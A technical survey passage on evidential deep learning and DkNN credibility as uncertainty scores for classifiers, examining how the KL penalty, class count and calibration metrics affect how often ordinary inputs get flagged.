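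The squared error alone does not reliably remove misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. A 6 drawn with a similar circle then also gets evidence for 0. If such 6s are rare, weakening the link between circles and 0 may raise the error on the 0s more than it lowers the error on the 6s, so the misleading evidence remains. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero on any example that the network can't classify correctly.

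They therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. For each training example, they reset the parameter of the labelled class to 1, leave the others unchanged, and measure the divergence of the resulting Dirichlet distribution from the flat one. Any evidence for a class other than the labelled one increases the penalty, while evidence for the labelled class doesn't affect it.

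The table shows the penalty when a ten-class network puts all its evidence on one class. The figures follow from the published formulas, with the penalty at full weight.

| Evidence for the chosen class | Loss if the class is right | Squared error and variance if it is wrong | KL penalty if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 2.76 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.64 | 13.42 |

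Raising the evidence for a class from 0 to 40 lowers the loss by 0.94 if the class is right and raises it by about 14 if it is wrong. Evidence of 40 therefore gives a lower average loss than no evidence only if the class is right for more than 94% of such examples. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 41%.

Suppose that a group of training images look alike to the network and that the class it predicts is right for 90% of them. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is 0.98 with no evidence, 0.79 with evidence of 5 and 1.54 with evidence of 40. Of these three levels, 5 gives the lowest loss, but its expected probability is only 0.40 and its vacuity is 0.67, so the network would be heavily underconfident. Without the penalty, evidence of 40 would give the lowest loss of the three.

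A user who put 0.40 into Chow's rule would flag these inputs whenever L/c was above 1.7, although flagging is worthwhile only when L/c is above 10. EDL can therefore be over-conservative when mistakes are fairly minor, but only if the user treats the expected probability as the actual chance of a right answer. Under the same assumptions, the best amount of evidence never falls as the share of right answers rises, so the inputs keep their order and a threshold set on calibration data could correct the problem.

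In real training, the penalty may reduce evidence less than this arithmetic suggests, because a large network can memorise many of its training labels, including the exceptions, and the penalty then rarely applies. But if people would label an ambiguous scrawl 4 half the time and 9 the other half, evidence for either digit is often evidence for the wrong class, so the penalty lowers the evidence for both and the vacuity, u, rises. Vacuity can therefore reflect ambiguity as well as a lack of data, which is one reason researchers dispute whether it measures epistemic uncertainty.

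Applying the full penalty from the start could stop the network from learning. Early in training, most answers are wrong, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to output no evidence for any class. Sensoy and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty by t/10 in epoch t (one epoch is one pass through the training data) until it reached full weight at epoch ten. This gives the network time to learn to correctly classify examples it first gets wrong.

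### Why squared error

Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms. One is the negative logarithm of the labelled class's expected probability, log S − log α_y, where y is the labelled class. The other averages the negative logarithm of that class's probability over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. In the ten-class example, both losses are about 0.20 when the labelled class is the one with evidence of 40.

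The paper uses squared error because the logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. It leaves the explanation to future work. Part of the reason may be that the logarithmic losses keep falling for longer as the evidence for the right class grows. Raising that evidence from 40 to 400 lowers either logarithmic loss by about 0.18, but lowers the squared-error loss by only 0.04.

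The choice therefore made the original method more cautious than a logarithmic loss would have. When belief is excessive on ordinary inputs, a given threshold on u flags fewer inputs and probably misses more errors.

### One pass instead of many

Two older ways of measuring uncertainty compare several answers to the same input. A deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, so the answers vary. Disagreement among the answers indicates that the training data did not determine the answer. An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation of one network, for both training and use. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training but still needs many runs per input.

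EDL needs one network and one forward pass (a single run from input to output), after which it adds up the evidence and does a few divisions. It doesn't need to store a large set of representations as DkNN does, but it usually requires training a network with the new loss.

Ulmer and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout runs and one EDL network on measurements of iris petals from three species. One test flower lay where two species overlap. The EDL network placed its probability between the triangle's corners for those two species, and most of the other methods' predictions fell there too. Another test flower lay far from all the training data, at about the same distance from each species. EDL's distribution was almost flat, while the ensemble and dropout predictions still favoured two of the species.

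The example shows the intended behaviour, but it has only two measurements per flower and three test points. The advantage comes from the evidence that this particular network learned to output away from the training data, not from the triangle itself, since an ensemble's answers can also spread across the triangle when its networks disagree. A network can more easily learn the wrong evidence for photographs, which have thousands of pixels.

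### Accuracy in the original tests

Sensoy and colleagues tested EDL with LeNet, a small image network with two convolutional layers. They used MNIST and five classes from CIFAR-10 (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The table gives the share of test images that each method classified correctly.

| Method | MNIST | Five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 76% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.5% | 84% |
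| Deep ensemble | 99.3% | 79% |
| EDL | 99.3% | 83% |

EDL's accuracy on MNIST was within 0.2 percentage points of the best method's. On the CIFAR-10 classes it beat plain softmax by 7 points, so in this experiment the new loss did not trade accuracy for uncertainty estimates. The softmax network's only stated protection against overfitting was weight decay, which penalises large weights. A stronger softmax baseline might have narrowed the gap.

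In these figures, every prediction with u = 1 counts as an error, since a network with no evidence has in effect given no answer. Accuracy on the other images could therefore have been higher. Because these predictions count as errors, they made up at most about 0.7% of MNIST images and 17% of the CIFAR-10 images. A rule that flags only inputs with no evidence was therefore not over-conservative on MNIST by ordinary standards.

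Sensoy and colleagues accepted only predictions whose uncertainty u was below a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy on the accepted images rose to 100%. However, they did not report coverage, the share of images accepted, and a method can reach perfect accuracy by flagging almost every image.

### Prior networks and posterior networks

EDL is one of several methods in which a single network outputs a Dirichlet distribution. These methods differ mainly in their approach to keeping the distribution flat on unfamiliar inputs.

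In 2018, Malinin and Gales introduced prior networks, which are trained on both ordinary and OOD inputs. The loss is lowest when the network outputs a distribution concentrated near the correct class's corner for ordinary inputs and a flat one for OOD inputs. The network therefore learns directly how to treat unfamiliar inputs, but training requires a set of OOD inputs, which may differ from those the system receives later.

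Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, need no OOD training data. They start each class at 1, as EDL does, and add a count based on the number of training examples in the class. A separate model estimates how common the input's internal representation is within each class, and this estimate scales the count:

α_k = 1 + N_k × density of the representation in class k

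N_k is the number of training examples in class k. If the representation is rare in every class, the added counts are close to zero and the distribution stays nearly flat. Like Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance, the score depends on how close the input is to the training data, so it relies on a representation that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

EDL has neither safeguard, because its network outputs the counts directly and is trained only on ordinary examples. The literature's labels for EDL can be confusing. Gao and colleagues treat it as a type of posterior network because it adds evidence to a flat starting point. Ulmer and colleagues also list it under posterior networks, but call it a prior network in the iris example.

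### The versions in use today

EDL now has several close variants, which most often change the function that turns logits into evidence. With a ReLU, small changes to a negative logit leave the evidence at zero, so the network learns nothing from a training example that has no evidence for any class. Gao and colleagues report that most recent work uses the exponential function or softplus, which is log(1 + exp(z)) for a logit z. Both always give more than zero evidence, so u never reaches exactly 1. The original rule of treating u = 1 as a refusal therefore no longer flags anything, and the user must choose a threshold.

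Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, describe the classical method as using either squared error or the averaged logarithmic loss, and say that users commonly add the KL penalty. Some recent variants drop the variance part or the penalty, or make the prior weight adjustable. An experiment on "EDL" may therefore use a loss that rewards quite different outputs than the original loss does. Without the penalty, the calculation that gave 0.40 above no longer holds.

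EDL is also closer to softmax than the terminology suggests. Hayta and colleagues point out that if α_k is the exponential of the logit, with no 1 added, the expected probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. Adding the 1 pulls them towards equal shares when the evidence is small. With exponential evidence and the 1 added, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top expected probability of 0.59 instead of softmax's 0.67, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 give about one third. Hayta and colleagues also prove that, for smooth losses, averaging the loss over the Dirichlet distribution differs from using the expected probabilities directly by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(S + 1). In the ten-class example, this difference is the variance part, 0.006.

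EDL is easier to try than related methods because more software libraries include it. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compare their uncertainty library, *probly*, with three others. Evidential classification is available in probly, Torch-Uncertainty and untangle, while posterior networks are available in probly and untangle, and prior networks only in probly. The fourth library, Lightning-UQ-Box, has only the version of EDL that predicts numbers instead of classes. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which score to use for detecting OOD inputs, including the top probability, the top logit and entropy. Because the score is chosen separately from the training method, two people who train the same EDL network can flag different inputs.

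## Mathematical results on how often each method flags ordinary inputs

DkNN compares each new input with a calibration set, so a user can calculate in advance the largest share of ordinary inputs it will flag on average. EDL provides no such limit, because its score depends on how much evidence the network has learned to output. Mathematical work on EDL therefore focuses on how much evidence the training loss rewards. Most of the results show problems with the method, but not all of them suggest that it flags too many inputs.

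### An upper limit for DkNN

The limit follows from Papernot and McDaniel's formulas. Suppose n calibration examples and one new ordinary input each have a nonconformity score for their true label. If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores.

The true label's p-value is at or below a threshold t when no more than t × n calibration scores are at least as large as the new input's. Let m be t × n rounded down. If no two scores are equal, this happens exactly when the new score is among the m + 1 largest, which has probability

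(m + 1) / (n + 1)

With t = 0.05 and 750 calibration examples, t × n is 37.5 and m is 37, so the probability is 38/751, or 5.06%.

The limit applies even though the true label of a new input is unknown, because credibility is the largest p-value over all the labels and so can't be smaller than the true label's p-value. Any ordinary input with a credibility of 0.05 or less therefore has a true-label p-value of 0.05 or less, and DkNN flags at most 5.06% of ordinary inputs on average. This limit is the same however well or badly the network is trained.

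The limit is slightly above 5% because DkNN's p-value omits the usual correction for the new input. With the correction, the limit would be 37/751, or 4.93%. With only ten calibration examples and t = 0.05, m is 0 and the uncorrected limit is 1/11, or 9.1%.

These figures are averages over possible calibration sets. If no scores are equal, the share of ordinary inputs with a true-label p-value of 0.05 or less varies between calibration sets of 750 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. A flag rate of 6% on new data therefore does not necessarily mean that something is wrong.

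The false-alarm rate is the fraction of correctly classified inputs that a method flags, so its limit is the overall limit divided by the accuracy. DkNN is 90.9% accurate on SVHN, so its false-alarm limit there is 5.6%.

### Why the actual rate can be lower

DkNN's scores are whole numbers, so ties are unavoidable. With four layers and k = 75, the MNIST network allows only 301 different scores for 750 calibration examples. A tied calibration score counts as "at least as large" in the p-value, so ties raise p-values and reduce the number of flags.

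Suppose that 60 of the 751 examples tie for the highest score. If the new input is one of them, 59 of the 750 calibration scores are at least as large as its own, and its p-value is 0.079. No ordinary input can then have a p-value of 0.05 or lower, so a user who expected to flag 5% of them flags none. Ties among the lowest scores don't change which inputs are flagged at a threshold of 0.05, but they raise the credibility of clear inputs.

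Wrong predictions can also lower the flag rate. When DkNN picks the wrong label, that label's p-value is at least as high as the true label's and may be above the threshold. DkNN then doesn't flag the input, even if the true label has very little support. The limit on flags therefore doesn't guarantee that DkNN flags its own mistakes.

The limit does not apply within each class either. If a type of traffic sign makes up 2% of ordinary inputs, DkNN could flag all of those signs and still stay below 5.06% overall. The limit also stops applying if ordinary inputs change after calibration, for example when a new camera takes darker pictures, because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

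### Credibility and the chance of a right answer

The limit on the flag rate depends on t and the size of the calibration set, but not on how often the network is wrong. On MNIST, DkNN gets 99.1% of test images right, so about 90 of its 10,000 answers are wrong. A flag rate at the limit would mean 506 flags, at least 416 of them on right answers. A network that got 4,000 of the 10,000 images wrong would have the same limit of 506 flags. A user who expects few errors, and little harm from them, can lower t to 0.01, which lowers the limit to 8/751, or 1.07%.

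The flag rate can be far higher if the user reads credibility as the probability that the answer is right. The average p-value of the true label is the probability that a calibration score is at least as large as a new input's score. By symmetry, this is

(1 + τ) / 2

where τ is the probability that two ordinary inputs have the same score. For a classifier that never makes a mistake, credibility is simply the true label's p-value. Without ties, its average credibility would be 0.5, although every answer is right. For the average to reach 0.99, two randomly chosen ordinary inputs would have to tie 98% of the time.

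If a user puts these credibilities into Chow's rule, the rule flags about half of the perfect classifier's answers at L/c = 2 and about 90% at L/c = 10. It should flag none in either case. The result is over-conservative even when mistakes do little harm, but only because the user has treated credibility as the probability that an answer is correct. Choosing t from the flag rate avoids the problem.

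Papernot and McDaniel compared credibility with accuracy. They sorted test inputs into bins by credibility and plotted the share of correct answers in each bin, treating a straight line as ideal. Softmax confidence looked closer to the line at first. But they noted that softmax confidence was above 0.8 on almost all the test data, while credibility used more of its range on harder datasets such as SVHN. However, if credibility is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the plot can follow the ideal line only when the classifier is right half the time. A more accurate classifier must depart from the line unless many of its credibility scores tie.

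### The number of classes in EDL

EDL's prior weight equals the number of classes, K, so a given amount of evidence has less effect when there are more classes. The table shows how the result changes with K when one class has evidence of 890 and the others have none.

| Classes | S | Expected probability | Vacuity u | Chow's rule flags when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 0.99 | 0.011 | L/c is above 100 |
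| 1,000 | 1,890 | 0.47 | 0.53 | L/c is above 1.9 |

A user who takes the expected probability at face value would therefore accept the ten-class answer unless a mistake was extremely costly, and flag the other when a mistake was only twice as bad as a flag. To reach an expected probability of p, the network needs evidence of

e = (pK − 1) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.99, the required evidence is 890 with ten classes and 98,900 with 1,000. How hard that is to reach depends on how the network turns logits into evidence. With a ReLU, the logit has to rise from 890 to 98,900 as the number of classes grows from ten to 1,000. With the exponential function, it only has to rise from 6.8 to 11.5.

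The training loss does push the network to make up some of the difference by outputting more evidence. When the evidence for the right class is 890, the squared-error loss is about 0.0001 with ten classes but 0.28 with 1,000, so adding evidence can still reduce the loss considerably in the 1,000-class case. The formula does not show how much evidence a trained network will output.

Within one task, K is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect how inputs rank by vacuity, but it can change how they rank by expected probability. Suppose one input has evidence of 890 for a single class, and another has 3,000 for one class and 300 for a second. With ten classes, their top expected probabilities are 0.99 and 0.91. With 1,000 classes, they are 0.47 and 0.70, so the second input now looks safer. When total evidence varies this much, changing the threshold does not fully undo the effect of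 K.

### Training without a penalty

Labelled images show the correct class but not how uncertain a network should be about the class probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, ask whether a network can learn the right amount of uncertainty from labels alone. Their results concern any second-order distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, such as the Dirichlet distribution in EDL.

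They set two requirements for a suitable loss. Minimising it should give uncertainty that shrinks, on average, as the number of training examples grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should converge to the true probabilities. Their test case is repeated tosses of one coin, so the network only has to learn the probability of heads.

A loss that is averaged over the distribution, as in EDL, fails the first requirement if it has no penalty term. In EDL's squared-error loss, the variance part gets smaller as S grows, while the error part depends only on the expected probabilities. Multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by ten therefore always lowers the loss. After seven heads in ten tosses, the distribution that minimises the loss puts all its weight on 0.7, as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Logarithmic losses averaged in the same way have the same problem.

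In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend this result to networks that take inputs, provided the network is flexible enough to fit any such distribution. They also observed this effect when they trained small two-class networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples without a penalty. The Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

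This result implies that the network flags too few inputs. The longer it trains, the more evidence it outputs, so fewer inputs from the same data have a vacuity above a fixed threshold.

The outcome is different when the loss uses only the expected probabilities, as in EDL's log S − log α_y. Parameters of (9, 1) and (900, 100) have the same loss because both give expected probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but their vacuities are 0.2 and 0.002. Jürgens and colleagues prove that the data can't be used to choose between such cases. In their experiment, repeated training on the same examples led to very different parameters. The scale of the uncertainty then depends on chance during training, so a fixed threshold could flag too many inputs or too few.

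### What the penalty leaves behind

The weight of the KL penalty, λ, sets how strongly the penalty pulls the distribution towards the flat one. Bengs and colleagues argue that the penalty only replaces one failure with another. If λ is too small, the network still assigns full certainty, and if λ is too large, some uncertainty remains however much data there is. They acknowledge that their proofs do not rule out a value in between that avoids both failures. The penalty applies to every training example, so its effect does not fade as data accumulates. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a prior applies once to the whole dataset, so enough data overwhelms it.

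Their simulation only partly supports this argument. They measured the entropy of the best distribution on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution). With λ = 0 or 0.00001, the entropy was 0 after only ten tosses. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, it fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, and was still falling.

That decline is what we would expect if the penalty were applied once to the whole dataset. On that assumption, a direct calculation for λ = 0.5 and 10,000 tosses gives an entropy of 4.37, which matches the published 4.369. If the penalty were applied to every toss, the entropy would hardly have changed as the tosses accumulated. The simulation therefore does not seem to show the lasting uncertainty that the paper warns about.

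In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and colleagues also object that Bengs and colleagues' proofs take the entropy of a distribution with all its weight on one point to be 0, when it is minus infinity. The correction matters for small λ, because such a distribution would incur an infinite penalty whenever λ is above 0. It therefore can't be the best one, although the best one may come very close to it. The result for training without a penalty doesn't depend on this step.

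Shen and colleagues go on to calculate exactly what the network should learn. They assume unlimited data and a network that reaches the lowest possible loss. For losses based on the averaged logarithm, with a penalty that pulls the whole distribution towards the flat one, the best parameters are

α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

where η_k is the true probability of class k for that input. The true probabilities add up to 1, so S is K + 1/λ and the vacuity is

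u = K / (K + 1/λ)

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. The table gives the results for an input whose label is certain, so an ideal classifier would report a probability of 1.

| λ | u, 10 classes | Expected probability, 10 classes | u, 1,000 classes | Expected probability, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
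| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

With λ = 0.1 and ten classes, a user who applied Chow's rule to the expected probability would flag perfectly clear inputs whenever L/c was above 2.2. With λ = 0.0001, the same user would accept them until L/c passed 1,000. Over-flagging can therefore be severe or almost absent, depending on λ, which the developer chooses. The theorem also shows that, under these losses, a smaller λ will make up for a large K but more training data won't.

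The expected probability of the top class is its true probability multiplied by 1 − u, plus u/K. In the theorem's limit, u is the same for every familiar input, so expected probability ranks these inputs exactly as the true probabilities do, and a user can correct all the excess caution by moving the threshold. Vacuity, u, can't rank familiar inputs in this limit because it is the same for all of them, so any threshold on it flags either all of them or none.

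Real networks don't reach the limit, but some of its effects appear in practice. Shen and colleagues trained four relatives of EDL, including posterior networks, on real datasets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. Mutual information here is the entropy of the expected class probabilities minus the average entropy of the lists of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. High mutual information from these networks is therefore poor evidence that more training data would help.

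### Ambiguous inputs under the original penalty

The formula above does not cover the original EDL loss. That loss uses squared error, for which Shen and colleagues' method gives no simple formula. Its penalty also differs from the one they analyse, because it excludes evidence for the labelled class.

The next table shows the difference for two classes. It lists the evidence that minimises the original loss for inputs whose labels are more or less consistent, assuming unlimited data and the penalty at full weight.

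| Share with the more common label | Best evidence | Vacuity u | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 for each class | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 4.4 for the common label | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 24 for the common label | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 100% | Grows without limit | Tends to 0 | Tends to 1 |

The lasting uncertainty disappears for clear inputs and remains for ambiguous ones. A vacuity u of 0.89 can therefore occur even when the network has seen a million such inputs, split evenly between two labels. Treating u as a sign of missing data would be misleading, but u may still suit a user who wants to avoid errors, since it rises with the chance of a mistake.

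The expected probabilities are somewhat too low. Chow's rule should flag an answer with a 90% chance of being right only when L/c is above 10, but the expected probability for that answer is 0.84, so the rule flags it once L/c passes 6.4. For an answer with a 99% chance of being right, the threshold falls from 100 to about 26. With two classes, the excess flags therefore appear when L/c is fairly high. With ten classes, the same penalty can lower the expected probability enough to cause excess flags when L/c is only 2, as in the earlier example with an expected probability of 0.40.

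In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) suggest that the penalty mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because it removes evidence wherever classes overlap. They trained 90 small networks on MNIST and compared the uncertainty for each digit with recall, the share of that digit's images that the network classified correctly. The correlation was −0.9975, so digits that were misclassified more often had higher uncertainty. For example, the 9s tended to have low recall and high uncertainty, unlike the 0s.

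The same test gave correlations of −0.40 for prior networks and −0.49 for EDL-GEN, a later version of EDL that generates its own OOD training examples. These results fit the explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because both methods also learn from OOD examples. Each test also compares whole digits, so it does not show how well the score separates right from wrong answers within a digit.

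The effect was stronger in text classifiers. Davies and colleagues trained a network to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A simple program given only the total S for each review could identify the class 94.3% of the time, about as often as the full network. The values of S had collapsed to roughly one number for each class. A threshold between the two would flag nearly every review that the network assigned to one class and almost none from the other. Many of those flags would be unnecessary, because the network was right about 94% of the time overall. No other threshold would do much better, since u hardly differs between reviews with the same predicted class. This is a stronger reason to expect excess flags from vacuity than a scale that is merely too high.

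### Training examples with no evidence

EDL can also give high uncertainty because training has stalled. A network learns from an example through the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, prove that this gradient is zero when the network outputs no evidence for any class, so a network with a ReLU learns nothing from such an example.

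With softplus or the exponential function, the gradient shrinks towards zero along with the evidence. The KL penalty does not help, because it acts only on evidence for wrong classes and tends to push examples towards the region where learning stops. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) again identifies these vanishing gradients as a basic limitation of the method.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the problem with four handwritten digits. A softmax network soon learned all four. An EDL network with a ReLU, trained with squared error and no penalty, learned two, then output zero evidence for the other two and was still getting them wrong after 100 rounds of training.

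The theorem leaves open whether a stuck example stays stuck, because training on other examples changes the same network and may move the stuck example back to a region where the network can learn from it. To see how often examples remained at low evidence on a harder task, Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a logarithmic loss and the penalty at full weight. After 200 passes through the data, they counted the training images whose average evidence per class was 0.01 or less, which means a vacuity of at least 0.99.

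| Function from logits to evidence | Training images with vacuity of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% |
| Softplus | 59% |
| Exponential | 97% |

Any ordinary threshold on vacuity would flag most of these images, although the network had trained on them. The theory and the experiment both suggest that the method flags too many inputs, at least with many classes and a strong penalty. The counts don't show how much of this is due to the stalled gradient and how much to the penalty's direct effect on evidence. Tiny amounts of evidence can still favour the right class, so with softplus or the exponential function, a lower threshold on S might recover some useful answers. With a ReLU and exactly zero evidence for every class, the output favours no class, so lowering the threshold would not help. Later repairs add a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the labelled class.

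### Relative uncertainty and intended caution

Some of these criticisms depend on a standard that EDL's users may not need it to meet. Jürgens and colleagues compare EDL's distribution for an input with a reference distribution, which shows how much an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities would vary if it were trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. If the predictions vary a lot, the data is not enough to determine the answer. They acknowledge that this spread depends on the classifier and is not a true value of epistemic uncertainty.

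The comparison used artificial two-class data, with training inputs on a line between 0 and 0.5. Over that range, the true probability of one class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back again. The reference was estimated by training 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples. EDL's range of plausible probabilities was much too narrow without a penalty. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened it, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially beyond 0.5, where there was no training data. No value of λ tried between 0 and 0.5 removed the mismatch.

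Jürgens and colleagues prove that for any source of data, there is some λ and some input for which EDL's distribution differs from the reference. This theorem about the penalty is weaker than the experiment might suggest, because a well-chosen λ could still work for most inputs. They describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget", the total uncertainty that the network distributes over the training inputs. At a fixed threshold, EDL flags too many inputs if this budget is too large and too few if it is too small.

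Jürgens and colleagues add that detecting OOD inputs requires only relative uncertainty. If unfamiliar inputs get higher scores than familiar ones, the user can choose a threshold whatever the scale of the scores. They suggest this is probably why EDL does well on such tasks. Shen and colleagues also accept that EDL detects OOD inputs efficiently, but they deny that its numbers measure epistemic uncertainty.

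*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, also uses EDL while accepting that its loss does not lead to the right distribution in theory. It treats the output as a rough guide to uncertainty. To stop the distribution from collapsing to a single point, it adds a reward for spreading probability over several explanations and ends training early. These changes address the complaint about false certainty, but the developer still sets the scale of the uncertainty.

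EDL's high uncertainty is also partly deliberate. Pandey and Yu criticise the zero-evidence region, but write that a reasonable model should place new, difficult and OOD inputs there. Flagging an OOD input that belongs to none of the classes is right whenever L exceeds c. The case for flagging is weaker for difficult inputs of a familiar kind. If the network would classify 70% of them correctly, flagging them is worse than accepting its predictions when L/c is below 3.3.

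Ulmer and colleagues warn that ordinary training does not ensure high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Their warning still applies despite Shen and colleagues' formula, because the formula describes the best output only for the kinds of input that appear in training.

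## Experiments on ordinary test data

When test images come from the same source as the training data, a flag is useful only if the network's prediction is wrong; otherwise it is a false alarm. These tests are the best place to look for false alarms, but few published ones count them directly.

### Credibility on ordinary images

A reliability diagram groups inputs with similar reported confidence into bins and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Accuracy equals confidence on the diagonal. The model is underconfident where points lie above the diagonal and overconfident where they lie below it.

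Papernot and McDaniel plotted reliability diagrams of credibility for MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB. Softmax confidence lay closer to the diagonal than credibility did but stayed mostly above 0.8, and they regarded the wider spread of credibility as an advantage. SVHN has many images that are hard to classify, and they found that the wider range of scores helped with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. They also noted that no dataset records how credible a prediction should be, and that full credibility may be undesirable for an ambiguous image.

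The argument is weak on ordinary data. The SVHN network classifies 90.6% of test images correctly, so its average confidence should be about 0.91, and confidence above 0.8 on most images does not indicate a fault. Credibility is a rank, so it would spread out even for a perfect classifier unless many scores tied.

Papernot and McDaniel found labelling mistakes in the datasets by searching for images that DkNN had assigned, with high credibility, to a class other than their label. The mistakes included an MNIST 4 labelled 9 and an SVHN 5 labelled 1. Some of DkNN's recorded errors are therefore correct answers, which matters on MNIST because it has so few recorded errors.

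In Sitawarin and Wagner's replication, DkNN classified 98.83% of 9,250 MNIST test images correctly, but its average credibility was 0.664. If credibility were a probability of being right, DkNN would be severely underconfident.

About 55% of the images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1. If no scores tied, only about 10% could fall in that range, so many images must have had the same small number of disagreeing neighbours, probably zero. If exactly 55% had no disagreeing neighbours and no other scores tied, the average credibility would be about 0.65, close to the measured value.

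A user who applied Chow's cut-off of 0.9 for L/c = 10 to these scores would flag the other 45%, or about 4,160 images. DkNN got only 108 images wrong, so it would have classified at least 97% of the flagged images correctly.

Sitawarin and Wagner also considered a much lower threshold, 0.1, because most of their adversarial examples had a credibility below it. On ordinary images, this threshold reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 91.15%. Accuracy could fall that far only if flagged images count as errors, in which case DkNN flagged about 710 correct predictions, a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. Papernot and McDaniel wanted predictions with low credibility to be almost always wrong, but at least 87% of the predictions flagged here were correct.

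Even if this threshold caught all 108 errors, flagging would be worse than acting on every answer whenever L/c was below about 7.6. DkNN with a threshold of 0.1 therefore flags too many of these images when mistakes do little harm.

Most of these false alarms are due to the threshold, though. Only 1.2% of answers are wrong, so even a perfect score would have flagged at least 600 right answers if it flagged as many images as DkNN did, about 8%. The experiment has no softmax threshold with the same flag rate, so it doesn't show whether DkNN chose worse images to flag than softmax would have.

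Sitawarin and Wagner expected a credibility threshold to be even less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more ordinary images have low credibility. The calibration limit makes this doubtful, because with 750 calibration examples a threshold of 0.1 flags at most about 10% of ordinary images on average on any dataset, and it already flagged about 8% on MNIST. DkNN also gets about 9% of SVHN images wrong, so a larger share of its flags there could prevent errors.

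### Accuracy without coverage

As the original evidence for EDL, Sensoy and colleagues reported that accuracy rose to 100% as they tightened the threshold on vacuity, but they did not report how many inputs were flagged. Their plot also has no softmax curve for comparison.

The five CIFAR-10 classes have 5,000 test images, and EDL's accuracy of 83% means it misclassified about 850 of them. A threshold that gives 100% accuracy on the accepted images could flag only those 850, or it could flag 4,990 and accept ten easy ones. The published curve would end at 100% accuracy in both cases, but the false-alarm rate would be zero in the first and nearly 100% in the second.

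An accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Some researchers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk-coverage curve. The threshold's value doesn't appear on either plot, so researchers can use either one to compare scores with different scales, such as vacuity and softmax confidence.

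Sensoy and colleagues plotted the curves for both datasets on the same vacuity (u) axis, although a u of 0.5 corresponds to total evidence of 10 on MNIST and 5 on the five-class task.

### Calibration error

Many later studies of EDL report expected calibration error, which reduces a reliability diagram to one number. For each bin b, it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignores the sign, and weights the gap by the bin's share of the inputs:

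ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in the bin and N is the total. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference between accuracy and confidence, an accuracy of 90% at a confidence of 0.8 adds as much error as an accuracy of 70% at the same confidence. The classifier is underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second, so we can't tell from the calibration error alone whether a fixed confidence threshold will flag too many inputs or too few.

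Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) give a more extreme example in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*. They trained EDL on CIFAR-100 with and without a gradual increase in the KL penalty. With the increase, the network learned normally and had a calibration error of about 0.075. Without it, training collapsed, and the network gave each of the 100 classes a probability of about 1%. It was right 1% of the time, so its calibration error was only about 0.0025.

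How many inputs the collapsed network flags would depend entirely on the score used. A threshold on expected probability would flag almost every input, but a threshold on vacuity would flag none, because the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, S, had grown to about 10 million, which makes the vacuity about 0.00001. The calibration error makes the network look excellent in both cases.

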